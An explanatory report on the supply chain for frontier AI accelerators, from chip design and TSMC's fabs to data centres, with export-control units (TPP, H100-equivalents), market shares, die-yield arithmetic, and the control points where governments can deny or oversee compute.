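# Where frontier AI chips are designed and made, where training compute sits, and where oversight can take hold

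## From chip design to data centre: the steps and the units

Companies train and run artificial intelligence on AI accelerators, processors built to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions, many of them at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same job. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes tens of thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months, usually in a single data centre.

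Hardly any firm makes an accelerator alone. One company designs the chip, another manufactures it, and others supply the memory, the chipmaking machines and the design software. The finished chips go to companies that can afford to house and power them. Governments have taken a growing interest in this chain because a trained model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, while the chips it depends on are physical objects that are hard to make and use a lot of electricity. Officials can count the chips, block their shipment or inspect them.

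### The chain in order

The H100, an Nvidia accelerator that began shipping in 2022, is a convenient chip to follow because many published counts of computing power use it as their unit.

Chip production starts with a design firm, in this case Nvidia. *How AI Chips Are Made* (Grunewald and Phenicie) describes how engineers settle the requirements, turn them into an abstract model of the circuit, and convert that model into a physical layout with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which they license from specialist firms. They also license ready-made circuit blocks, known as IP cores. Designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer and produces a set of files.

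Those files are tied to a factory. Its operator gives the designer a process design kit, which contains the data needed to draw and check circuits for one manufacturing process, so the finished layout will not fit a rival's process. Lin points out in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that design software and intellectual property are easier to transfer than machines, which may make design hard to control over the long term.

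The files go to a foundry, a company that runs chip factories (fabs) to make other firms' designs. Mask makers turn the layout into photomasks, which work like stencils. The fab takes in the masks, blank silicon wafers (typically 300 mm across), chemicals and gases, and repeats a short cycle many times. It deposits a layer of material, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through the mask, develops the pattern and etches away the uncovered material. Early cycles form the transistors, and later ones form the metal wiring between them. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. After hundreds of steps, the wafer is covered with copies of the same circuit, each of which will become a die, a rectangular piece of processed silicon. Contamination or a faulty machine can ruin dies, and the share that survives, called the yield, directly affects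 profit.

A fab needs knowledge as well as machines and materials. *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists both explicit knowledge, which a newcomer can license, reverse-engineer or steal, and the know-how of the people who run the plant.

Meanwhile, a memory manufacturer makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in its own fabs. It processes wafers of DRAM, the type of working memory ordinary computers also use, then stacks the dies and connects them vertically through the silicon. It ships the finished stacks to the packager.

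The packager is either the foundry or a contractor that specialises in assembly and test. It cuts the processor wafer into dies, tests them, discards the bad ones and joins the good ones with HBM in a single package. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes the H100, does this with a method it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Final tests follow, including a "burn-in" at extreme temperatures and voltages. A failure this late is expensive, because the packager loses good memory along with the processor.

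Server manufacturers then mount the packaged chip on a board and build it into a server with ordinary processors and network cards. For the main version of the H100, NVIDIA (2024) listed servers with four or eight GPUs; its later NVL72 product connects 72 newer GPUs in one rack. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, separates the chip from the data centre at about this point. In its cost estimates, the accelerator consists of the logic die, packaging, HBM, substrate and board, and excludes network switches, host processors, cooling, power supply and the building.

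The data-centre owner supplies those. The owner may be a hyperscaler (one of the very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft), an AI developer, or a firm that rents out capacity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the power draw of the processors in one NVL72 rack at over 100 kilowatts, about ten times what a rack commonly draws in a data centre without AI. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips. At 72 to a rack, 100,000 GPUs fill about 1,400 racks and draw about 140 megawatts, not counting the power used for cooling.

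The chain ends with the training run. An AI developer runs its own code on text, images or other data to produce the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds.

### What is inside an accelerator

An accelerator's processor calculates far faster than memory can supply it with data, and much of the accelerator's construction follows from this mismatch. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, while its memory, according to NVIDIA, delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second. To avoid waiting for data, the processor therefore has to do nearly 300 operations for every byte it fetches.

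In the layout that Epoch AI describes in a comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's chips, stacks of HBM sit right beside the logic die, which does the arithmetic. Both rest on an interposer, usually a passive piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, which links them through thousands of short connections. This gives the memory far more bandwidth than it would have if connected through a circuit board.

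A single logic die cannot be much larger than about 850 mm². To fit more computing power in one package, designers have to place several dies side by side, and the size of the interposer limits how many fit. The H100 has one logic die and room for six HBM stacks, of which five are active in the most common versions. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, combines two large dies with eight HBM stacks. "Chip" can mean either a die or the whole package, so anyone using a chip count needs to check which was counted.

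### The units, and one conversion

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single multiplication or addition. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the compute used in a training run is measured in total FLOP. Halving the bits a chip uses for each number roughly doubles its speed.

Manufacturers' figures for chip speed need careful reading. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. According to an early edition of the datasheet, this figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips zeros in the data, and the speed is half as high without it. Lockwood's technical reference page on the chip gives the speed without sparsity (the "dense" value) as 989.4 trillion.

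US export rules use a unit of their own, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because datasheets already count such a step as two operations, so in practice one takes the dense datasheet figure and multiplies by the number of bits. For the H100 that gives 989.4 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the speed doubles, the bit length halves and the answer is the same. Where the answers differ between bit lengths, the highest counts. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) works through one of its thresholds, 4,800 TPP, which a chip meets with 300 trillion operations a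 second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8. The H100 exceeds it more than three times over.

Analysts who want to add up unlike chips convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's TPP by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Applied to its ratings for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's B300, a late Blackwell chip, the method gives:

| Chip | Rated speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth |
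|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 at 16 bits | 15,800 | 1 | 3.35 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 at 8 bits | 8,000 | 0.5 | 4 TB/s |
| B300 | 13,500 at 4 bits | 54,000 | 3.4 | 8 TB/s |

The last column shows the limits of the one before it. A B300 is worth nearly seven of the Huawei chips by TPP but only two by memory bandwidth. H100-equivalents also ignore software and the links between chips, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real performance is probably lower than its rating suggests because its software is less mature. For some purposes, these omissions make a large difference. Entries from November 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI chips* introduce a separate index for running models, which includes memory and chip-to-chip communication. By that index, world capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic alone.

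Getting from speed to a training total takes one more assumption, the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice. At an assumed 40 per cent, one H100 running for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) performs

989.4 × 10¹² × 7.776 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A hundred thousand of these chips perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Both results are proportional to the 40 per cent figure, and a run that used 8-bit arithmetic throughout could in principle perform twice as many operations.

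### Why training needs so many chips at once

Epoch AI's data-centre study estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. On the assumptions above, this would take a single H100 some 40,000 years and 100,000 H100s about five months. Earlier models used fewer chips. Grunewald and Phenicie cite an estimated 10,000 Nvidia V100s for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported 25,000 A100s for GPT-4 in 2023. They also cite an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40 per cent of the growth in training compute to using more chips, 33 per cent to longer runs and 27 per cent to better chips.

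To train a model, that many chips have to work as one machine. Each chip typically processes its share of the work, then exchanges results with the others so that all of them update the same model before the next step. A slow link or a broken chip can hold up the rest. The time chips spend idle and waiting for data grows with their number, which is the main reason utilisation is well below 100 per cent. Keeping the chips at one site helps. Epoch AI notes that a network across several data centres can fail at more points. In late 2025, its best guess was that single-site training would remain normal for two years, though it called this far from clear.

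Inference is the use of a model after training, when its weights are fixed and it answers requests. Each request is a small job, and an operator can spread millions of them over many sites. Inference also needs a different balance of hardware from training. Reading the user's prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer requires fetching the weights from memory repeatedly, so memory bandwidth matters more. Huawei makes different versions of the Ascend 950 for these two stages.

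Training and inference use much of the same hardware. NVIDIA, for example, presents the H100 as a chip for both. Counting the accelerators in a building therefore shows how large a training run it could support, but very little about whether one is under way.

### Where a chip is "in"

When people say a chip is "in" a country, they may mean its location, its owner's nationality, its user's nationality, or the state whose law applies to it. Suppose a Singaporean company keeps servers in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to the local subsidiary of a Chinese firm. The chips are located in Malaysia, but their owner is Singaporean and their user is Chinese. Malaysian law governs the building, and US export law may still apply to the chips years after their sale. Real arrangements can be more complicated, and Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*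 (2025) describes how one party may own the data centre, another may own the computing equipment, and others may guard the site or use the computing power.

The differences have legal consequences. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarises BIS guidance of May 2026, which confirms that the licence requirement for advanced chips depends on where the parent company is headquartered, wherever the subsidiary is located. (D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.) WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS had earlier treated renting differently, advising that a company selling computing power as a service exported nothing because the customer received no hardware, software or technology.

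In November 2026 BIS issued a rule that bases licensing on how chips are used. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s. A foreign operator can also need authorisation if it starts renting chips that are already installed to such a customer.

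### Control points

A control point is a step in the supply chain where an authority can block, count or inspect what passes through, and where customers cannot quickly switch to another supplier. A step that only a few firms perform today is still not a control point if customers can switch within months.

Authorities can use a control point for denial, which means keeping chips, or the means of making them, from particular buyers. They can also use it for oversight, which means letting the chips reach the buyer while learning how many there are, where they are and perhaps what they do. These two uses can conflict. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Huawei turned to a separate manufacturing chain for its Ascend chips after US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. An inspector who relied on TSMC's records would not find the chips from that chain.

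## Where frontier AI chips are designed

Four of the five largest designers of AI accelerators, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, are headquartered on the west coast of the United States. The fifth, Huawei, is based in Shenzhen. The location of a company's headquarters matters legally because a government can most easily give orders to companies based in its territory. All four American firms also design chips abroad, so their headquarters are a poor guide to where their engineers work.

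The sales figures in the table come from Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* and cover the last quarter of 2025. They compare chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers. The last column lists places where each company designs chips of any kind, since companies rarely disclose which office worked on which part of an accelerator.

| Designer | Headquarters | H100-equivalents sold | Share of the five | Outside design partners | Design sites abroad |
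|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | California | 2.96 million | 65.5% | | Israel, India, Taiwan, China |
| Google | California | 976,000 | 22% | Broadcom (US), MediaTek (Taiwan) | Israel, India, Taiwan |
| AMD | California | 226,000 | 5% | | India, China, Canada |
| Amazon | Washington State | 221,000 | 5% | Marvell (US), Alchip (Taiwan) | Israel |
| Huawei | Shenzhen | 132,000 | 3% | | Mainly in China |

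### How firm the shares are

Nvidia's share of the AI chip market depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI's figures show that by the end of 2025 the company had sold about half of all accelerators but over 66 per cent of the computing power, because its chips are faster than most. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper on the concentration of AI's inputs, cites analysts' estimates that give the leading firm 86 per cent. Measuring by revenue would give a similar figure. Epoch AI's sales table lists Nvidia's H100 at $25,000 and Google's TPU v6e, which does 93 per cent as much arithmetic, at about $4,000, the amount Google pays its supplier. The share of computing power is the better guide to who can train what.

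All these numbers are estimates, and most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of two. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures. It can check its Nvidia model against totals disclosed by the company's chief executive, who said Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. The model's estimate was 2.54 million. Epoch AI had much less information about Amazon. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at about 2.5 million, based on two large data centres built for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI cut that to 1.4 million in March 2026, after Amazon had disclosed volumes of its own. In January 2026 it had also raised its estimate of Google's TPU computing power by 36 per cent. Nvidia would still lead despite errors of this size,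 but the order of AMD and Amazon could change.

### Where the engineers work

Nvidia's largest research and development operation outside the United States is in Israel. It grew out of Mellanox, a network equipment maker that Nvidia bought in 2020, and its engineers design much of the hardware that joins thousands of GPUs into one machine. Nvidia also employs thousands of engineers in India. AMD calls its campus in Bengaluru its largest design centre. Annapurna Labs, an Israeli start-up that Amazon bought in 2015, designs Amazon's accelerators and now has teams in Israel and Texas.

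According to You and colleagues, Google designs the overall architecture of its TPU, and Broadcom, a Californian chip firm, turns it into a physical layout and orders the chips from TSMC. In effect, Google buys its own chips from Broadcom. Broadcom is therefore a good source for an official who wants to know how many TPUs exist, because it has the order records. Google has since added MediaTek of Taiwan as a partner, and Counterpoint Research, in *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026), expects this to put more pressure on Broadcom. Amazon also uses outside firms, Marvell and Taiwan's Alchip, but You and colleagues report that they earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from the TPU.

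The four companies have their headquarters in the United States, but accelerator design also takes place abroad. Washington does not have sole control over this work, but it can limit what a foreign office receives because US export rules cover technology as well as goods. A company may therefore need a licence to share controlled design data with its own engineers in Shanghai. When reports of a planned Nvidia research centre there appeared in May 2025, the company replied that it was not sending GPU designs to China for modification.

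The US Commerce Department has less control over what engineers in overseas design offices already know. An engineer in Haifa or Bengaluru who has spent ten years on frontier chips takes that experience to the next employer, and the host government has more say over that than the department does. Firms such as Alchip and MediaTek are also subject to Taiwan's own export controls, and Taiwan added Huawei to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025. A company can also change its legal home, as Broadcom did in 2018 when it moved from Singapore to the United States.

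### A file that needs a factory

All five designers are "fabless", meaning they own no chip factories and pay a foundry to make their chips. This spares them the cost of a factory and leaves them with most of the profit. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, while Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Margins like that are one reason large customers started designing their own chips. Amazon's Trainium2, for example, reportedly costs the company about $4,000 apiece and has two-thirds of the H100's rated speed.

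A fabless company produces design files, which cost almost nothing to send from California to Taiwan, or to a thief or a front company. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) recounts a case in which dies that TSMC made for a Chinese firm called Sophgo turned out to match those in Huawei's Ascend 910B, although export controls barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. The US rules that now sort chip designers into "approved" and "authorised" ones address this weakness.

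A chip design is of little use without a foundry willing to make it. The Chinese start-up Biren announced its BR100 accelerator in 2022, and by its published specifications it was the fastest on the market. Restrictions on TSMC then kept it from reaching customers, and it never went into large-scale production. Biren still had the design and its designers, but the layout fitted only TSMC's process, so the company could not simply send it to another foundry.

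Even with permission, a designer needs advanced production capacity, which is scarce and reserved well ahead. Analysts can estimate chip output from these reservations. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's allocation of packaging capacity to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. A newcomer with an excellent design has to find room in the same schedule, behind customers who order chips by the million.

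### Design software and licensed circuits

Synopsys and Cadence, both Californian, and Siemens EDA, a German-owned business that grew out of a company in Oregon, lead the market for electronic design automation software. The top three suppliers hold 74 per cent of it, according to Akimitsu, who uses market figures for 2025. To compare concentration between markets he uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index,

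HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …),

where each s is one supplier's share of the market, written as a fraction. A monopoly scores 10,000. Design software scores 2,030, about the same as a market split evenly between five firms, and only a little above the 1,800 at which US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated. It is the least concentrated of the chipmaking steps for which he has an index. The figure covers design software of every kind, however, and a team working on a 3 nm accelerator probably has fewer suppliers to choose from.

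Designers usually create an accelerator's arithmetic units themselves and license some of the circuits around them, such as memory interfaces and high-speed links. Synopsys and Cadence sell many of these circuits alongside their chip-design software. Arm, a British company majority-owned by SoftBank of Japan, is the main supplier of general-purpose processor cores. Nvidia's most common Blackwell systems pair every two GPUs with one of its Grace processors, which has Arm cores. Designers can instead use cores based on RISC-V, an open standard that anyone may use without paying for a licence.

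In May 2025 the US government tried using chip design software as a control point. The Commerce Department sent letters telling the three leading suppliers that they needed a licence to sell to customers in China. Synopsys halted its sales and services there and suspended its financial forecasts. The department withdrew the requirement in early July, after Beijing and Washington reached a trade understanding under which China was to ease its restrictions on rare earth exports. The suppliers then restored access.

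The episode shows that Washington can cut off supply within days, even from a supplier with a German owner. It is harder to tell how much harm a longer cut-off would do, because this one lasted only six weeks and designing a chip takes a year or more. Customers who are cut off keep their unfinished designs but lose updates, technical support and, once their licences run out, the use of the tools. Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean already cover part of the design process, and the cut-off gave their customers a reason to help them cover the rest.

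Akimitsu's analysis also explains why a government would deny designers the software rather than raise its price. When the price of an input rises, the cost of the product rises only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If software made up 2 per cent of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would make the chip 2 per cent more expensive. Denying access to the software would prevent the designer from producing the chip at all.

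### CUDA and the rise of the TPU

CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, gives its customers another reason to stay. AI developers mostly write their models in a general framework such as PyTorch, which uses a routine that Nvidia or its users have tuned for the chip for each calculation. Someone has to write new routines for another company's accelerator, and engineers lose time whenever one is slow or faulty.

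Chinese developers have felt this most. Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN, twelve years after CUDA, and Blablová and Rahman report complaints about its crashes and poor documentation. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and other customers to help them move their code. ByteDance and Tencent planned to run finished models on Huawei's chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, over 90 per cent were trained on Western hardware. Blablová and Rahman think the main cause was probably that China could not make enough chips, so this figure is weaker evidence of lock-in than it looks.

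Researchers elsewhere have had more choice and still mostly use Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's count of the hardware named in research papers, shows that mentions of AMD's accelerators rose from 251 to 472 in a year and mentions of Huawei's Ascend 910 rose from 137 to 213. Both were behind Apple's consumer computers, which had 998. But the count covers only open publications, and the largest buyers of accelerators publish little about how they train their models.

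Those buyers have begun to look elsewhere. Google wrote its own software for the TPU and, until 2026, was the only company to receive the chips directly from Broadcom. Anthropic had by then placed two orders worth $21 billion, according to Mint's *Nvidia and Broadcom’s AI chips will go head-to-head. How they compare* (2026). By the quarter from May to July 2026, Anthropic had overtaken Google as Broadcom's largest customer, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* (2026). Broadcom had also started shipping OpenAI's first accelerator by then. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026) estimates that roughly 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

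Price explains much of the TPU's appeal. The bank UBS, quoted in Mint, expected an average TPU to sell for $10,500 to $15,000, while analysts commonly put the price of an Nvidia Blackwell chip at $40,000 to $50,000. UBS judged the latest TPU about equal to Nvidia's GB300 at running models and half as fast at training them. At between a fifth and three-eighths of the price, the TPU still does more training per dollar, at least before the buyer pays for the extra racks and power. It is less attractive to a developer in a hurry. UBS passed on an anecdotal estimate that a training run of 35 to 50 days on Nvidia's newest chips would take about three months on TPUs. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom's chief executive claims the next TPU matches or beats Nvidia's newest generation, but he has a commercial interest in the chip.

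The growth of the TPU does not yet show that Nvidia is losing ground. Google's chips roughly doubled in nine months, from 976,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 to 2 million. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter also doubles about every nine months. If the market followed that trend and the two TPU estimates are comparable, Google's share was still about 22 per cent. Forecasts do point to a shift towards custom chips. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) cites a projection that shipments of custom accelerators will grow by 44.6 per cent in 2026 and those of general-purpose GPUs by 16.1 per cent.

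The TPU shows that some buyers depend on CUDA much more than others. A university group with a few dozen GPUs has no one to spare for rewriting code. Anthropic, which is also by far the biggest user of Amazon's Trainium, can pay engineers to make its models run on several kinds of chip, and a handful of companies like it do most frontier training. So far, their alternatives to Nvidia are mostly chips designed by other American companies and made by TSMC. US officials lose little oversight when these companies switch, provided the rules cover all of those designers. If a Chinese developer switches to Huawei, its main domestic alternative, the new chips no longer come from an American designer.

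## Where the processor wafers are made

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon send their accelerator designs to TSMC, which processes most of their wafers in Taiwan. Its advanced fabs there are in four cities on the island's western side, along a strip about 240 km long from Hsinchu in the north to Kaohsiung in the south.

Each fab works at one or more process nodes, which are generations of manufacturing technology with names such as "5 nm" and "3 nm". A smaller number means the transistors are closer together, but it no longer describes a dimension on the chip. TSMC's "4 nm" process is an improved version of its 5 nm process.

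| Fab | City | Most advanced processes | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 15 | Taichung | 7 nm | In production |
| Fab 18 | Tainan | 5 nm and 3 nm | In production |
| Fab 20 | Hsinchu | 2 nm | In production and expanding |
| Fab 22 | Kaohsiung | 2 nm | In production and expanding |
| Fab 25 | Taichung | 1.4 nm | Under construction, volume production due in 2028 |

TSMC's *Contact Information* lists the city of each working fab. SemiWiki's *Semiconductor Gigafab (Giga Fabrication Plant) Wiki* links Fab 18 to the 5 nm and 3 nm processes, and TrendForce, a market research firm, describes the plans for Fab 25.

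Fab 18 currently matters most for AI. The H100 and Blackwell use versions of the 5 nm process, and Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to 3 nm. Phone makers usually adopt a new node first, and accelerators follow a year or more later. In the third quarter of 2026, 3 nm accounted for 33 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue, 5 nm for 28 per cent and 2 nm for only 8 per cent, according to *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026).

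The table will go out of date quickly because a fab can change nodes. NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026) reports that TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm equipment to 3 nm. TSMC is also adding two 3 nm fabs in Tainan, one due to start in the first half of 2027 and the other a year later.

TSMC's website puts the combined capacity of its six largest Taiwanese fabs at over 13 million wafers a year. The whole company's capacity is above 17 million. The annual report gives the same 13 million for only four of the six fabs, excluding the two new 2 nm ones. Those two probably add little, since TrendForce reports an expected 20,000 to 25,000 wafers a month at one of them, Fab 20, or at most 0.3 million a year. Most of the 13 million wafers are not for AI, and some are made on processes as old as 0.13 micrometres.

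### How large Taiwan's share is

The most often quoted figure for Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic, meaning the most advanced processors as opposed to memory, is 92 per cent. Akimitsu presents it as a 2025 market figure but credits it to research from 2021. The US Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group published the same number in 2021 for factory capacity below 10 nm in 2019, when South Korea had the other 8 per cent. In their 2024 update, which used the same cut-off, Taiwan had 69 per cent of capacity in 2022 and South Korea 31 per cent.

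Taiwan's share of AI accelerators is higher than its share of capacity. The four American companies among the five largest designers sold about 97 per cent of the group's computing power in the last quarter of 2025, and TSMC makes the processor dies for all four. Taiwan's own share is below 97 per cent because a few of those dies come from Arizona, where TSMC has run a 4 nm line since late 2024. TSMC does not publish the split, so Taiwan's exact share is unknown. All of TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm production was still in Taiwan in October 2026.

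The accelerator share is the better guide to where today's training chips come from. The capacity share is more useful for identifying who else could make them, and it shows that South Korea has advanced fabs that the large AI designers mostly do not use.

### Samsung and Intel

Samsung makes advanced logic chips at Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek in South Korea, and is preparing a fab in Taylor, Texas. It began 3 nm production in June 2022, about six months before TSMC, but this did not win it the large accelerator designers as customers. Samsung has mainly used its 3 nm and 2 nm processes to make processors for its own phones and watches. Its biggest outside order came in July 2025, when Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for a future AI chip, intended mainly for cars and robots, to be made in Taylor.

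Intel's most advanced process, 18A, is roughly comparable to TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm. Intel started volume production on 18A in Chandler, Arizona, in late 2025, beginning with its own laptop and server processors. Microsoft and Amazon have announced plans to have chips made on 18A, though Amazon's is a networking chip for AI servers. TSMC makes Intel's own accelerator, Gaudi 3.

Intel and Samsung have both had trouble keeping to their plans. Chip designers want the next nodes to carry power on the back of the wafer, which frees the front for signals. 周 notes that Intel meant to introduce this at its 20A node but cancelled that node, and that Samsung plans its version for 2027. Intel moved the technique to 18A, which puts it ahead of TSMC in backside power. TSMC's first such process, A16, was due to be ready in the second half of 2026.

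TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors in October 2026 that every AI customer was working with TSMC, NOWnews reports, though those customers may also place some orders elsewhere. But a buyer could not quickly move a current accelerator to Samsung or Intel, because it would have to repeat much of the design work and testing. Both companies are realistic alternatives for a chip whose design has not yet started.

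### Why so few fabs do this work

Advanced fabs cost so much that their owners need to keep them full, and only a company with a great many customers can do that. TrendForce cites a Taiwanese newspaper's estimate that each new 2 nm fab costs about NT$300 billion, or some $9.4 billion at recent exchange rates. If such a fab makes 25,000 wafers a month for five years, the initial investment comes to about $6,300 a wafer, before materials, power and staff. If the fab runs half empty, that figure doubles.

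Larger fabs also have operating advantages. In a published comparison, TSMC rates operating costs as high for a fab that handles about 10,000 wafers a month, medium at 25,000 and low above 100,000. Larger fabs also finish wafers sooner and adapt more easily to changes in demand. The comparison is part of TSMC's marketing and gives no cost figures, but the pattern is plausible because a large fab can route wafers around a stopped machine. TSMC had 534 customers in 2025 to fill its lines. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new plant and equipment in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

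The second advantage is experience. Engineers find the causes of defects by running wafers, measuring them and adjusting the process, so a foundry with more orders has more evidence. The *Business Activities* chapter of TSMC's 2025 annual report describes central teams that develop new processes and teams at each fab that improve existing ones. Employees registered more than 656,000 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025. Most are probably minor, but together they suggest how much a rival would have to work out for itself. TSMC's main research centre is on the same road as Fab 20, so the people who developed the 2 nm process are close by when something goes wrong.

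These two advantages explain why TSMC dominates, but it could in principle build large fabs anywhere. It stays in Taiwan partly because a fab in another country would start with fewer suppliers and trained people nearby. TSMC reports that most of its chemical suppliers have put their new operations near its main fabs, and that most suppliers of polishing materials have moved closer or plan to. It also runs a semiconductor programme with 19 Taiwanese universities, in which more than 19,000 students had enrolled by 2025.

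Customers commit to TSMC early. TSMC's management said on an earnings call, in remarks reproduced on the industry forum SemiWiki, that it now works with customers at least two to three years ahead. TSMC and its partners offer about 93,000 ready-made circuits and design components for its processes, and a customer that leaves has to find equivalents or design its own.

TSMC depends on its customers too. Its two largest accounted for 36 per cent of revenue in 2025, and a fab is expensive to leave underused if their orders fall. TSMC therefore doesn't rely on orders alone when it plans capacity. NOWnews reports that it sent teams to the United States to see how far cloud companies had got with their data centres and whether they had enough power. These checks give TSMC some of the information that a government would want for oversight.

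TSMC is still building mainly in Taiwan. IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026) quotes a senior executive as saying that 25 plants are under construction worldwide, 13 of them in Taiwan, compared with five or six new plants a year in the past. A month later, Wei gave figures of 13 in Taiwan and five or six fabs abroad over the next few years. The totals differ, and both include packaging plants in Taiwan, so neither directly measures wafer capacity.

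### How many good dies a wafer gives

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough in theory for 88 dies of 800 mm², which is about the size of an H100 die. Only about 60 whole dies fit, because rectangular dies leave gaps along the wafer's curved edge and the fab cannot use the outermost few millimetres.

Some of the 60 will have defects. If defects fall at random across the wafer, the share of dies with none is

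perfect share = exp(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. Foundries rarely publish current values of D. Taking 0.1 as a reasonable value for a mature process, an 800 mm² die has on average 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 defects, and exp(−0.8) is about 0.45. Only 27 of the 60 dies are perfect.

| Die area | Whole dies per wafer | Perfect at 0.1 defects per cm² | Perfect at 0.2 defects per cm² |
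|---|---|---|---|
| 800 mm² | about 60 | 45% (27 dies) | 20% (12 dies) |
| 400 mm² | about 135 | 67% (90 dies) | 45% (61 dies) |

Halving the die area raises the share of perfect dies to 67 per cent. The 90 small dies make 45 pairs, each with as much silicon as one large die, so the same wafer yields two-thirds more perfect silicon. Designers cannot simply keep making dies smaller, because sending signals between dies takes more power than sending them within one, and the connections between dies take up space.

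The last column shows why experience matters so much. A newcomer with twice as many defects gets 12 perfect large dies from a wafer that costs about as much to process. The formula slightly underestimates the number of perfect dies, because real defects tend to cluster and so spoil fewer dies than the same number scattered at random.

Designers include more circuits than the product needs, so many imperfect dies are still usable. The H100 die has 144 identical computing blocks, and the main version of the product uses 132, so Nvidia can switch off up to 12 faulty blocks and still sell the die as that version. It can sell some dies with more faulty blocks as a slower model. Memory on the die can also have spare sections. A defect in circuits that the whole chip shares, such as the control logic, is much more likely to ruin the die.

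The same formula gives a rough estimate of the gain. If a defect ruins a die only when it lands in a particular 28 per cent of its area, or about 2.2 cm² of an 800 mm² die, the usable share is exp(−0.1 × 2.2), or about 80 per cent. The real percentage depends on the design and is a trade secret, but a workable assumption for later calculations is that 80 per cent of the 60 dies on each wafer are usable, which gives 48 good dies.

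At 48 dies per wafer, 100,000 H100s need about 2,100 wafers, ignoring losses in packaging. The same number of Blackwell chips, with two dies each, needs about 4,200. A fab that processes 100,000 wafers a month gets through 2,100 in less than a day. The processors for a very large training cluster are therefore a small order for a foundry, and officials who look only at total wafer output would have little chance of noticing it.

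### The machines inside the fab

TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy their most important machines from the same few suppliers. ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, is the only company that builds extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In each scanner's light source, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, turning them into plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses.

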